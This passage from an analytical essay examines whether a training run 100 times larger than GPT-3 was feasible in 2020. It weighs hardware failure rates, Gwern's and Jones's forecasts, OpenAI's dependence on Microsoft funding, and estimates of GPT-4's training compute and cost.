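Hardware failures would have made a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 risky in 2020. If hardware had failed as often per chip as it did in Meta's OPT-175B run, a run on 32,400 chips would have stopped about every 25 minutes, often before the software had recovered from the last failure. At the lower failure rate of the machine that trained BLOOM, it would have lost a chip every one or two hours. Engineers can handle this with frequent checkpoints, spare servers and automatic restarts, but in 2020 few people had built such systems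 for a single model, and nobody had done it at this size. A team that went straight from GPT-3 to a run this large would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on its first attempt.

### Whether conviction was the missing resource

Gwern accepted that such difficulties existed but thought they were minor. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that models with trillions of parameters would require "merely thousands of GPUs" and perhaps 10 to 100 million dollars, and that scaling GPT-3 up 100 times might cost a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Google and DeepMind had the hardware, the budgets and the people, so Gwern concluded that the limiting factor was human.

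Gwern argues that OpenAI had less to lose than its rivals by betting everything on scale. It could not match DeepMind's staff or funding and would have lost by competing with DeepMind's methods, so a failed bet would only leave it where it was already heading. A rich laboratory with a successful programme had something to protect. Its researchers would have had to admit that years of difficult work mattered less than they had thought, and Gwern expected most of them to explain GPT-3 away instead. Ilya Sutskever, whom the essay quotes, similarly said that the field already had the ideas but lacked data, computing power and then the conviction that combining them would work.

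Jones and Gwern agreed about the resources, but Jones thought GPT-3 would change executives' minds. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and suggested watching whether groups beyond the usual few began to train large models. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, Gwern noted that no new model had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

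That observation was weaker evidence than it seemed, because DeepMind was already working on Gopher. Gwern wrote in 2022 that both Google laboratories had since shifted heavily towards scaling. Neither forecast was quite right, because rivals changed course faster than Gwern expected, but none aimed for a hundredfold increase over GPT-3. They aimed to match it or improve on it by a factor of two to eight.

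Nine months after the essay, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" the fears in it. Jones still believed that a large overhang existed, but the people with budgets had been harder to convince than expected. Jones thought one error was to treat a personal reaction as typical, having dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3 and knowing of no one else who had. Jones now considered a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 before January 2022 very unlikely, but gave one 10 times larger a substantial chance. Neither happened. PaLM came closest, with eight times GPT-3's compute, and appeared three months after the deadline.

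Another commenter explained the gap by comparison with established carmakers, whose executives could easily have thought at any time in the previous 15 years that they should build electric cars because these were the future, yet who moved very slowly. Gwern agreed that carmakers had always seen the change as far enough away to need only a small research programme. On this view, managers may believe in scale in general and still see no reason to spend $800 million this year. A laboratory's director can approve a $5 million run from a research budget. A cluster for the hundredfold run would have needed approval from the top of the company, where fewer people had followed the evidence.

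The strongest evidence against the conviction argument is that OpenAI did not attempt the run in 2020 or 2021 either. Its leaders believed in scale more than anyone, but they did not have the money. On 1 October 2020, the date given in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, describes the exchange as text messages. Musk had just complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI by licensing GPT-3. Altman replied that Microsoft was still the best source of the money and required the least compromise.

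Altman was defending an unpopular deal, so he had a reason to make the need sound large. He was also writing about years of competition with DeepMind, not about one run. But OpenAI could not have afforded even the one run. Renting the chips for the hundredfold run at list price would have cost four times what OpenAI spent in 2018, and buying the cluster would have taken most of Microsoft's first billion. According to The Verge, Altman asked Musk later that month for advice about another Microsoft investment, and Microsoft invested another 2 billion dollars in 2021.

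OpenAI's progress therefore depended on how much Microsoft's managers believed its claims. Kevin Scott testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had been "very skeptical" that those claims would come true, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). He recalled that OpenAI wanted giant data centres full of very expensive computers and networks. Scott had championed the investment, so he looks better if others doubted it, but his testimony is consistent with what Microsoft's managers had written about OpenAI in 2018.

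OpenAI's pause may have had causes besides money. Lohn and Musser suggested at the time that the company had turned from building a bigger model to developing products based on GPT-3, such as the programming assistant Codex. It also lost staff when Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

### GPT-4 as a test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 27 months after it published GPT-3. Its report on the model gave no figures for size, hardware or training compute, so the numbers in circulation are outside estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which did not name its sources, reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s, a chip Nvidia had been selling since 2020, for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation. Those figures imply roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 67 times the training compute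 of GPT-3 and two thirds of the run Jones had imagined.

The cost of GPT-4's training run is less certain than its size. SemiAnalysis suggested about 63 million dollars, assuming a dollar per chip-hour, while Cottier and colleagues estimated 40 million from hardware and energy costs. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars to train, but that figure may include experiments and staff. The two lower estimates put the run itself within Gwern's range of 10 to 100 million, though it took more than the "thousands" of GPUs that Gwern had expected. Buying servers for 25,000 A100s would have cost about 620 million dollars at Nvidia's launch price. OpenAI could use them because Microsoft had built the cluster.

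GPT-4 also shows that engineers could solve the coordination problem without a new generation of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had raised the batch size to 60 million tokens by the end of the run, close to the 70 million required by the pipeline calculation above. SemiAnalysis attributes the modest utilisation partly to the many failures that forced restarts from a checkpoint.

Even if every step had gone well, a company that started in July 2020 would not have had such a model until the autumn of 2021 at the earliest. The A100 had only just gone on sale, and a customer who ordered 32,000 at once would have waited perhaps half a year for them. Installing and testing the cluster would have taken some months more, and the run itself another three. The staff would have had to learn to run 32,000 chips without the two years of practice that OpenAI had before GPT-4. They would probably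 also have given the model too many parameters for its training data, because DeepMind had not yet published the Chinchilla results. A rich company that committed immediately might have finished most of a year before GPT-4, but with a worse model for the same amount of computing.
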